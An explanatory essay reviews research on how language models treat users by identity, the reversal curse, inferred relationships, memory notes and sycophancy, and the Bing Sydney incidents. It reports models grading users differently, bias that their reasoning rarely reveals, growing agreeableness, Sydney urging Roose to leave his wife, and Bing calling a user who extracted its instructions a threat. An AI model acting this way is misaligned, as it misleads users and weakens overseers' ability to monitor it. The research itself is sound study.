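Zhong and colleagues also tested 24 models outside Claude Code, using a plain instruction that identified the user as Askell. The models were versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini Flash, DeepSeek and GLM. For comparison, the researchers used two ordinary names with Gmail addresses and the same two names with Anthropic addresses.

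| Measure | Models with a lower score for Askell | Significantly lower |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its own behaviour | 22 of 24 | 16 |
| Grade for a quoted reply | 21 of 24 | 13 |
| Grade for a reply presented as the model's own | 22 of 24 | 12 |

The last column counts only results that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many models. No model had a significant shift in the other direction. Newer models didn't have consistently larger or smaller shifts than older ones.

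The results are similar across companies, so something peculiar to Anthropic's training is unlikely to be the whole cause. However, the table compares Askell with the Gmail users, so it combines the effect of her name with the effect of her affiliation with Anthropic. The affiliation alone had a significant effect in many of the models, though it was smaller and less consistent. Therefore, not all 22 models are evidence that a model responds to Askell in particular.

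The researchers repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, leaving out only the estimates of problem-solving ability. The group results were similar. Confidence fell by 1.39 points for famous AI people with constructed addresses and by 1.64 for those with published ones. When the model saw only the address, the drops were 0.81 and 0.65. Grades fell by 0.05 to 0.08. Safety figures again took eight of the top ten places, but they were not the same eight people. Yudkowsky came first, with an average shift of 3.41 standard deviations across four outcomes, and Askell came 45th.

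If both models were responding to one simple trait, such as being a safety researcher, we would expect more similar rankings. The difference could mean that each model has its own associations with particular people. It could also mean that the models respond to different traits, or that the order changed because only one of them ran in Claude Code.

Angel Diaz, an invented affiliation twin with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second on GLM-5.2, with an average shift of 2.40 standard deviations. Noise alone would give an average of about 0.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GLM-5.2 can't have learned anything about an invented researcher, so either the employer or the associations of the name must be responsible. An employer can therefore produce a larger shift than nearly all the famous people do. On Claude, Diaz ranked 37th. Giving several other ordinary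 names the same Redwood address would show whether his name contributed.

### Influence that the reasoning doesn't mention

In the main Claude experiment, reading the model's reasoning would have revealed very little about whether it gave some users special treatment. The researchers searched 14,066 trials, concentrating on the people with the largest and smallest shifts. The reasoning mentioned who the user was in 118 trials (0.84%) and raised the possibility of an evaluation in 213 (1.5%). These mentions are too rare to explain the shifts, and the results without reasoning show that the user's identity can matter even when the model doesn't write about her.

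Older models mentioned the user in their reasoning much more often than most newer ones. In the tests of Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. The newer models' behaviour still changed with the user's stated identity, even though most of them rarely mentioned the user, so the researchers worry that such effects are becoming harder to monitor.

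Part of the decline may come from how the researchers could observe and count mentions of the user. For some commercial models they had only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a passing remark about the user. They also counted a trial without any reasoning as one without a mention, so a model that reasons less often would tend to score lower. The classifier reliably found mentions of the user in a hand-checked sample of 74 cases.

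Where the identity appears may also matter. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared cues in users' messages with cues in tool results, such as a file or web page the model had opened, and found that models' reasoning acknowledged the cues in users' messages more often. Claude Code supplies the e-mail address and memory file as background, which may make Claude less likely to comment on them than if the user had introduced herself. Placement can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-4.6 also got Askell's identity from a background instruction and mentioned it most of the time.

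### What the answers measure

Two of the four tasks ask Claude to predict its own behaviour or ability, and such predictions are unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did in nine behavioural tests, and found a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The models tested included Sonnet 5, and the leading models predicted their behaviour no better than smaller ones did.

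A five-point drop in confidence therefore doesn't mean that Claude would behave differently in a real dilemma with Askell, and a lower estimate of its chance of solving a problem doesn't mean that it would solve fewer problems for her. Still, Claude tells her something different from what it tells another user, which is enough to show that her identity affects its answers. The borderline requests are closer to ordinary use because Claude answers them, but those results are noisier, and on GLM-5.2 no individual had a significant shift in suspicion.

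The grading results are also direct judgements, and they depend on how much freedom the model has. Telling Claude that GPT had written the reply, or asking it to be objective, narrowed the gap between users but did not close it. The gap disappeared with one published set of marking criteria and with three of four detailed sets written by AI models, but not with the longest. An assistant asked only for "comments" on a draft has no criteria, so the writer's identity may influence its response more than these results suggest.

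Experiments that change a text's author instead of the user have had mixed results. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that revealing a manuscript's authors lowered a model's rate of recommending rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. The prestige of the author's institution mattered most. But *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that the author's identity made no significant difference for either of the two models it tested. One model's scores averaged 7.43 for anonymous papers, 7.44 for papers by prestigious authors and 7.38 for papers by less prestigious ones.

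### A hand-picked roster and a simulated user

The sizes of the effects aren't typical of Claude or of famous people. The researchers chose the AI figures by hand and included many safety researchers because they suspected the models would treat them differently. They also ran small pilots first and kept the tasks that showed an effect. Most of the tasks they dropped involved more objective questions that Sonnet already answered very well, such as whether a transcript showed a model cheating at its task. They chose Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 partly because these models had shown some of the largest effects. Repeating the experiments on GLM-5.2 helps with the problem of model choice, but the repeat used the same people and tasks.

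The roster also groups people by field and fame rather than by their dealings with chatbots, so it can't show whether a widely read conversation with a chatbot, such as the journalist Kevin Roose's, makes a difference.

Yudkowsky objected that the model knows on some level that it isn't really talking to him, and said he would like to compare its answers with those it gives when he asks the questions himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #181* (2026), infers from this that the effects should be larger when the user really is Askell or Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher whose name produced large shifts. This is plausible, because a real user's prose and files would help to confirm who she was, and Claude's hedging about Nico Rosberg shows that a name alone can leave it unsure.

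A real session could also weaken the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, but by only 3.87 points when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding came between the profile and the question. Zhong and colleagues suggest that long sessions might instead give a model more opportunities to adapt to its user. Their experiment used short fixed prompts, so it didn't test either possibility.

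No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Later papers that cite the study include *Social Priors* (2026), which is about how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, and Holmov and colleagues' paper on user vectors. The researchers have published their prompts and nearly 674,000 transcripts, so others can check the analysis without running the models again.

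The cause of the effects is unknown. The researchers think it very unlikely that any company trained a model to treat particular researchers differently, and they found no evidence that the people named had sought such treatment. They stress that the results show how a model responds to a name and are not evidence about the conduct, views or trustworthiness of the person named. Bender's 14 points of extra suspicion, for example, reflect Claude Sonnet 5 and the text it learned from.

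## Relationships between people and with returning users

Claude answers differently when the context names Amanda Askell as the user, and some people would call that a relationship. But the word can refer to several abilities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A model may have learned that one person is another's mother. It may guess from the way two people talk that they are friends. Or it may draw on earlier conversations when responding to a returning user, which is what most people mean when they say an assistant knows them.

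### A celebrity's mother

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how common this was. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked for each parent's child, GPT-4 gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. These figures understate the gap, because the second question covered only parents GPT-4 had already named.

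GPT-4 and the first Llama models were both much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent. A more likely explanation than privacy training is that text about a famous family usually starts with the famous member. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people, which would include many celebrities' parents, but the first Llama models had no such training.

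Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people so they could control whether the name or the description came first. In one set of facts the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and in the other the description did. Each set had 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
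|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed the film, the model gave Barrington's name no higher probability than a random name. Larger models, more data and examples that stated facts about other people in both orders didn't help. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a fact in its context.

This probably happens because a sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. A database, by contrast, can store one link between two records and follow it from either end.

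A model may link two people in only one direction when one of them appears in the training text mainly because of the other. Suppose profiles of Hester Quillane mention her brother Edmund, a retired dentist. A model trained on them might name Edmund when asked about her family. But if Edmund opens a chat and signs his name, the model might not connect him to his sister or her books about canals.

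### Whether models still have the problem

The gap is much smaller in recent models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in the reverse order. Letting it reason before answering shrank the gap from about 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the models and were easier for nine of them.

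Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. But the multiple-choice and reasoning results could both come from facts stored in only one direction, from child to parent. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options, a model can recall his mother and check whether she matches. When reasoning, a model can generate the names of several actors and check each one's mother.

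GPT-5 may also have reached 74% without reversing the facts itself, because many Wikipedia facts appear on other pages too, and some of those pages probably give them in the opposite order. In the controlled training experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training a model on both orders made its accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. In the same experiments, models that failed at reversal still understood what inverse relations mean.

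Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined what changes inside a model that has learned to answer reversed questions. They used two training methods that hide some of the words and have the model fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict the name at the start. On facts about invented celebrities, the methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4% and 45.0%. When training never hid that name, accuracy was zero.

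The researchers then compared the model's activations just before it answered a question with those just before it answered the reverse question. If the model had stored a single two-way fact, the two sets should have been closer to each other than to the activations for unrelated facts. They remained far apart, and a linear classifier found no distinctive step leading from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. However, the models were small, and a linear test could have missed a more complicated connection.

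A model could learn family ties as two-way relations, but ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with a billion weights, which then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) overcame the reversal curse with a different model design and no specially reversed data.

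### Family ties in unfamiliar words

Models' answers also depend on the words used for a family tie. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) wrote 500 family puzzles in two versions. In one puzzle, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is Eric's parent, and the model must work out how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines "wug" as the relation between siblings and "nuk" as the relation of parent to child, then gives the same facts as wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). The answer to both is "aunt".

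| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Ordinary words, with reasoning | Invented words, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, all four models did better with ordinary words than with invented ones, by 5.4 to 35.6 points. In one puzzle, Adam is married to Kevin, and Iris is Kevin's parent. All four models correctly called Adam her son-in-law in the ordinary version. In the invented version, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relationship to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

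The invented versions are longer, and the facts may come in a different order, so the words themselves may not account for the whole gap. The smallest Qwen model also lost many points for answers outside the permitted list, such as "sister". Nearly all of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from puzzles about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, the gap was 1.4 points, which could be chance.

When a model answers at once, its skill with families seems to depend heavily on the language people ordinarily use about them. If it always handled "parent of" as an abstract relation between two people, replacing "parent" with "nuk" shouldn't matter. Pashby acknowledges that the models may handle the relation abstractly once they have translated the invented words, and that the failure may be in the translation. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the gap between ordinary and invented words almost disappeared.

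The facts in these puzzles are all in the context, so the weights supply only general knowledge about families. A saved note saying that Hester Quillane was Edmund's sister would work the same way. The model could probably use that note to answer either who Edmund's sister was or who Hester's brother was, because Berglund and colleagues found no reversal problem with facts in the context.

### Friends or strangers

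A model may also infer a relationship that nobody has stated. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 20-second clips of two people discussing a question such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the 96 pairs already knew each other and half had just met. Every pair answered the same kind of question, so the topic didn't indicate whether they knew each other. The researchers tested 26 models and had about 90 people judge each type of clip.

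| Type of clip | Average person | Majority vote | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 49.9% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Audio | 56.3% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Video with sound | 60.9% | 71.9% | 66.7% |

No model was reliably better than guessing (50%) at telling from a transcript whether two speakers knew each other. The differences between the best models and people's majority vote could also be chance. But the best models answered "strangers" much more often than people did. With audio, the best one correctly identified 93.8% of the strangers but only 39.6% of the pairs who knew each other, while the majority vote got 62.5% and 64.6%. Seeing the speakers helped people but not the best models.

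Most assistants read text, so the transcript result is the most relevant to them. They may still be able to recognise a friendship in an ordinary chat, where a user may mention "my oldest friend" or a holiday that two people took together. Girard and colleagues chose their task to exclude such clues. With or without them, the model needs no prior information about the two people and would make the same guess about any pair who talked the same way.

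### Who would be friends with whom

Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, had three versions of GPT-4.1 choose friends for 50 invented people from short descriptions. They generated 192 networks, varying the country, the language of the prompt and the way they asked. For each trait they calculated

H = share of friendships between people with the same trait ÷ share expected by chance.

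If 30% of random pairs belong to the same political party and 60% of the friendships do, H is 2.

When the model chose one person's friends at a time, or revised the network over several rounds, politics usually had the highest ratio. The models divided people by party more than studies have found in real online networks. When the model produced the whole network at once, age had a higher ratio (H = 1.82) than politics (1.61). Prompting in Hindi instead of English sharply changed how often friends shared a religion, but hardly changed how often they shared a political affiliation.

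These ratios are hard to compare across traits because the highest possible ratio depends on how often random pairs share the trait. Only 4.6% of random pairs counted as sharing interests, so that ratio could in principle exceed 20, while the ratio for gender can't exceed 2 if half of random pairs are of the same gender. Comparing the same trait under different prompts is safer, and those results varied a good deal even though the 50 people stayed the same.

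The people were invented, so the models were applying general expectations about who gets on with whom. The way the researchers asked determined which expectations mattered most. An assistant may be doing the same thing when it assumes that a user and her neighbour are close because they vote the same way.

### How a saved note reaches a later chat

An assistant usually gets its history with a user from saved memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ChatGPT. In one example, a user asks for cheap meals that will give him more energy during the day. ChatGPT answers and also sends a message to a tool called "bio", saying that he wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The tool saves the sentence outside the model and confirms the update.

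When he starts a new chat weeks later, the software can put that sentence in the context along with his new message. The model processes it like any other text and may suggest lentils. If the software put the same sentence in a stranger's context, the model would probably suggest lentils to the stranger too.

Users rarely decide what ChatGPT saves. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to research. The histories of 65 people contained saved entries, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked, though the true share of requests may be a little higher because a search for such phrases would miss requests worded differently.

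OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 35% of the people with saved entries had health information in those entries. About half of all entries recorded something psychological, most often a desire. One entry described a user's fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions.

On average, 84% of the words in an entry appear somewhere in the user's conversations or earlier entries. Dash and colleagues report this as 84% of entries being directly grounded in what users wrote, but word overlap is a weak test of accuracy. "User dislikes Nirvana" would overlap almost perfectly with a history in which the user praised Nirvana and disliked something else. The researchers also ran a more informative test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversations. GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14%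 as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

At that rate, a typical user has about three doubtful entries. Some are probably true, since GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others are reasonable guesses, such as recording that a user likes Nirvana after he asked for similar bands, but the model may treat these guesses as facts in a later chat.

### Using a history well

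An accurate note about a user can still make a reply worse if the model uses it badly. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalisation into working out facts about a user, choosing the relevant ones and using them to write a better reply. It compares real conversations with the simulated ones that researchers often use to test personalisation systems.

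The first step was harder with real people. The share of facts that annotators judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher than in the simulated conversations. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that a user was learning French because she had asked for one translation. Others came from treating the content of a task as information about the user. For example, a made-up cover letter led to the claim that the user had five years' experience in marketing.

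ChatGPT's own notes did better in Dash and colleagues' study, perhaps because ChatGPT saved something after only about one in eleven messages in the conversations they examined. Zhang and colleagues instead had Llama 3.3 70B list everything it could find about each user. They also identified users by internet address, so some "users" may have been several people sharing a connection.

At the second step, the models selected 20–40% more facts as relevant than human annotators did. At the last step, human judges rated the personalised reply no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, although language models acting as judges usually preferred the personalised one. The human judges were hired annotators, and the users themselves might have appreciated touches that meant nothing to anyone else. Still, these results give reason to doubt that a longer history always leads to better treatment.

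A user's history also goes out of date. In a test with more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 sessions each, models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 chose the reply that best suited the user's current situation only about half the time. Those models are old now, but someone who has moved house or stopped eating meat may still get advice based on a note from before the change.

### Notes that make a model agreeable

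In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State linked personalisation to agreement. They tested whether a history with a user makes a model less willing to criticise. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as too agreeable if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

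The models answered without any history, with a student's conversations, or with a short profile that a model had distilled from them.

| Model | Too agreeable with no history | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
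| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving each student somebody else's profile with the same instruction would test this. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the wrong profile hardly changed how often models agreed.

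Some of the effect does not depend on the user. Unrelated, computer-generated conversations of similar length raised the rate at which Gemini was too agreeable by 9 points, and Llama's rate by 15. The Llama figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude many contexts that made it produce gibberish. According to MIT EECS, Jain takes the results to mean that a conversation's length sometimes matters more than its content. An assistant could therefore become more agreeable over a long chat even if the user has revealed almost nothing about herself.

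Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models adapted political explanations to the students' views. The models did so only when they could correctly infer those views from the conversations, and the change was at most about half a point on a four-point scale.

Saved notes would therefore be a surprising cause of bluntness, unless they include a request for frank criticism. The woman whose assistant is always blunt could check her notes for such a request.

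A returning user shouldn't rely on the assistant's own account of what it remembers. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, describes a user who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot whether it remembered their last conversation. It said it did and offered to show him, but produced only an empty box.

### Kevin Roose and Sydney

The best-known case that looks like a relationship held in a model's weights involves the journalist Kevin Roose. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose recalls a two-hour conversation on Valentine's Day 2023 in which Sydney, the Bing chatbot's persona, tried to break up his marriage. The New York Times published his article about the conversation two days later, and many other outlets covered the story.

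For months afterwards, readers sent Kevin Roose screenshots of chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. The most striking example, which Longreads quotes him describing, came more than a year after the conversation. Somebody asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose "these days", and it replied with several paragraphs of complaint, ending "I hate Kevin Roose."

Roose believes that AI companies trained later models on web stories about Sydney, which led the models to associate his name with the end of a prominent chatbot. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), the AI researcher Mark Riedl similarly told him that text on the internet can become "memorialized in the language model".

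This explains why a Meta model could be hostile to someone who had upset Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. Meta's model had no part in that conversation and no access to Microsoft's records of it, but it could have learned about it from published accounts. If the hostility came from the model's weights, it reflected the person's public reputation.

That reputation would still count as stored individual knowledge, because a model couldn't infer Roose's famous conversation with Sydney from his profession. The hostility is harder to explain. Bjarnason, a web developer, argues that the model was only reproducing the most common response to Roose on the internet, which was dislike. But a model could also produce the rant without having read any insults about him. In fiction, an AI that talks about the man who brought down another AI is often resentful, and Llama may have been continuing that kind of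 story.

These explanations predict different behavior. If the model is repeating public opinion, it should also be hostile when asked to describe Roose's reputation or to write about him as a newspaper columnist would. If it is continuing a story, it should be hostile mostly when it speaks as a chatbot about its own feelings. Roose's view that the models "saw me as a threat" adds little to the second explanation, because a model can write a character who feels threatened without feeling threatened itself.

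The evidence for the hostility is also weak. Readers had little reason to send Roose screenshots of polite answers about him. The question put to Llama assumes that the model has feelings about Roose and suggests that they have changed, so it might have produced a rant about other people too. Asking the same question many times about Roose, other technology columnists and invented ones would show how much his name contributed to the hostility. Web search would have to be turned off, and a model with a training cutoff before February 2023 would be another useful comparison.

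Most of these replies were also about Roose rather than addressed to him. Showing that a model treats Roose himself differently would require a comparison with someone who shares his affiliation, such as an invented journalist at the same newspaper.

### Marvin von Hagen and the web search

Marvin von Hagen, a student who had persuaded Bing's chatbot to print its confidential instructions, was another early target of its hostile replies. In an exchange Willison reproduces, von Hagen later gave his name and asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him. It listed his university and Twitter follower count, mentioned his posts about its instructions, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety".

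Before Bing answered, the screen showed that it was searching the web for von Hagen's name. The results put his posts in the context, which gave the model everything it needed to describe him as an attacker, so it could produce a reply that easily passes for a grudge without remembering him. Von Hagen had also asked whether protecting Bing's rules from him mattered more than not harming him, and that question already suggested a conflict.

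The weights almost certainly contained nothing about the leak, because von Hagen published the instructions in February 2023 and, according to them, the model's knowledge ended in 2021. If he had deleted the posts and they had disappeared from the search results, Bing would have had nothing to accuse him of. Roose couldn't have removed his reputation from Llama 3 that way, because deleting an article doesn't change a model already trained on it.

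### What a remembered encounter would require

A model's weights could in principle retain something from a private conversation if the company trained the model on users' chats. To test this, a volunteer could mention an invented, unpublished detail in her chats, such as the name of a boat, and let the company train on them. Once the company released a new model, she could turn off memory and search and ask it what her boat was called. Other people would ask what their own boats were called, to show how often the model gave that name by chance.

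She would probably get no answer. In the experiments with invented biographies, models could seldom retrieve a fact from a name if the training data stated it in only one wording. Her chats would probably mention the boat once or twice, perhaps without her full name, in training data of trillions of tokens. Roose's conversation had a much better chance of being retained, because newspapers and websites retold it many times in different words.
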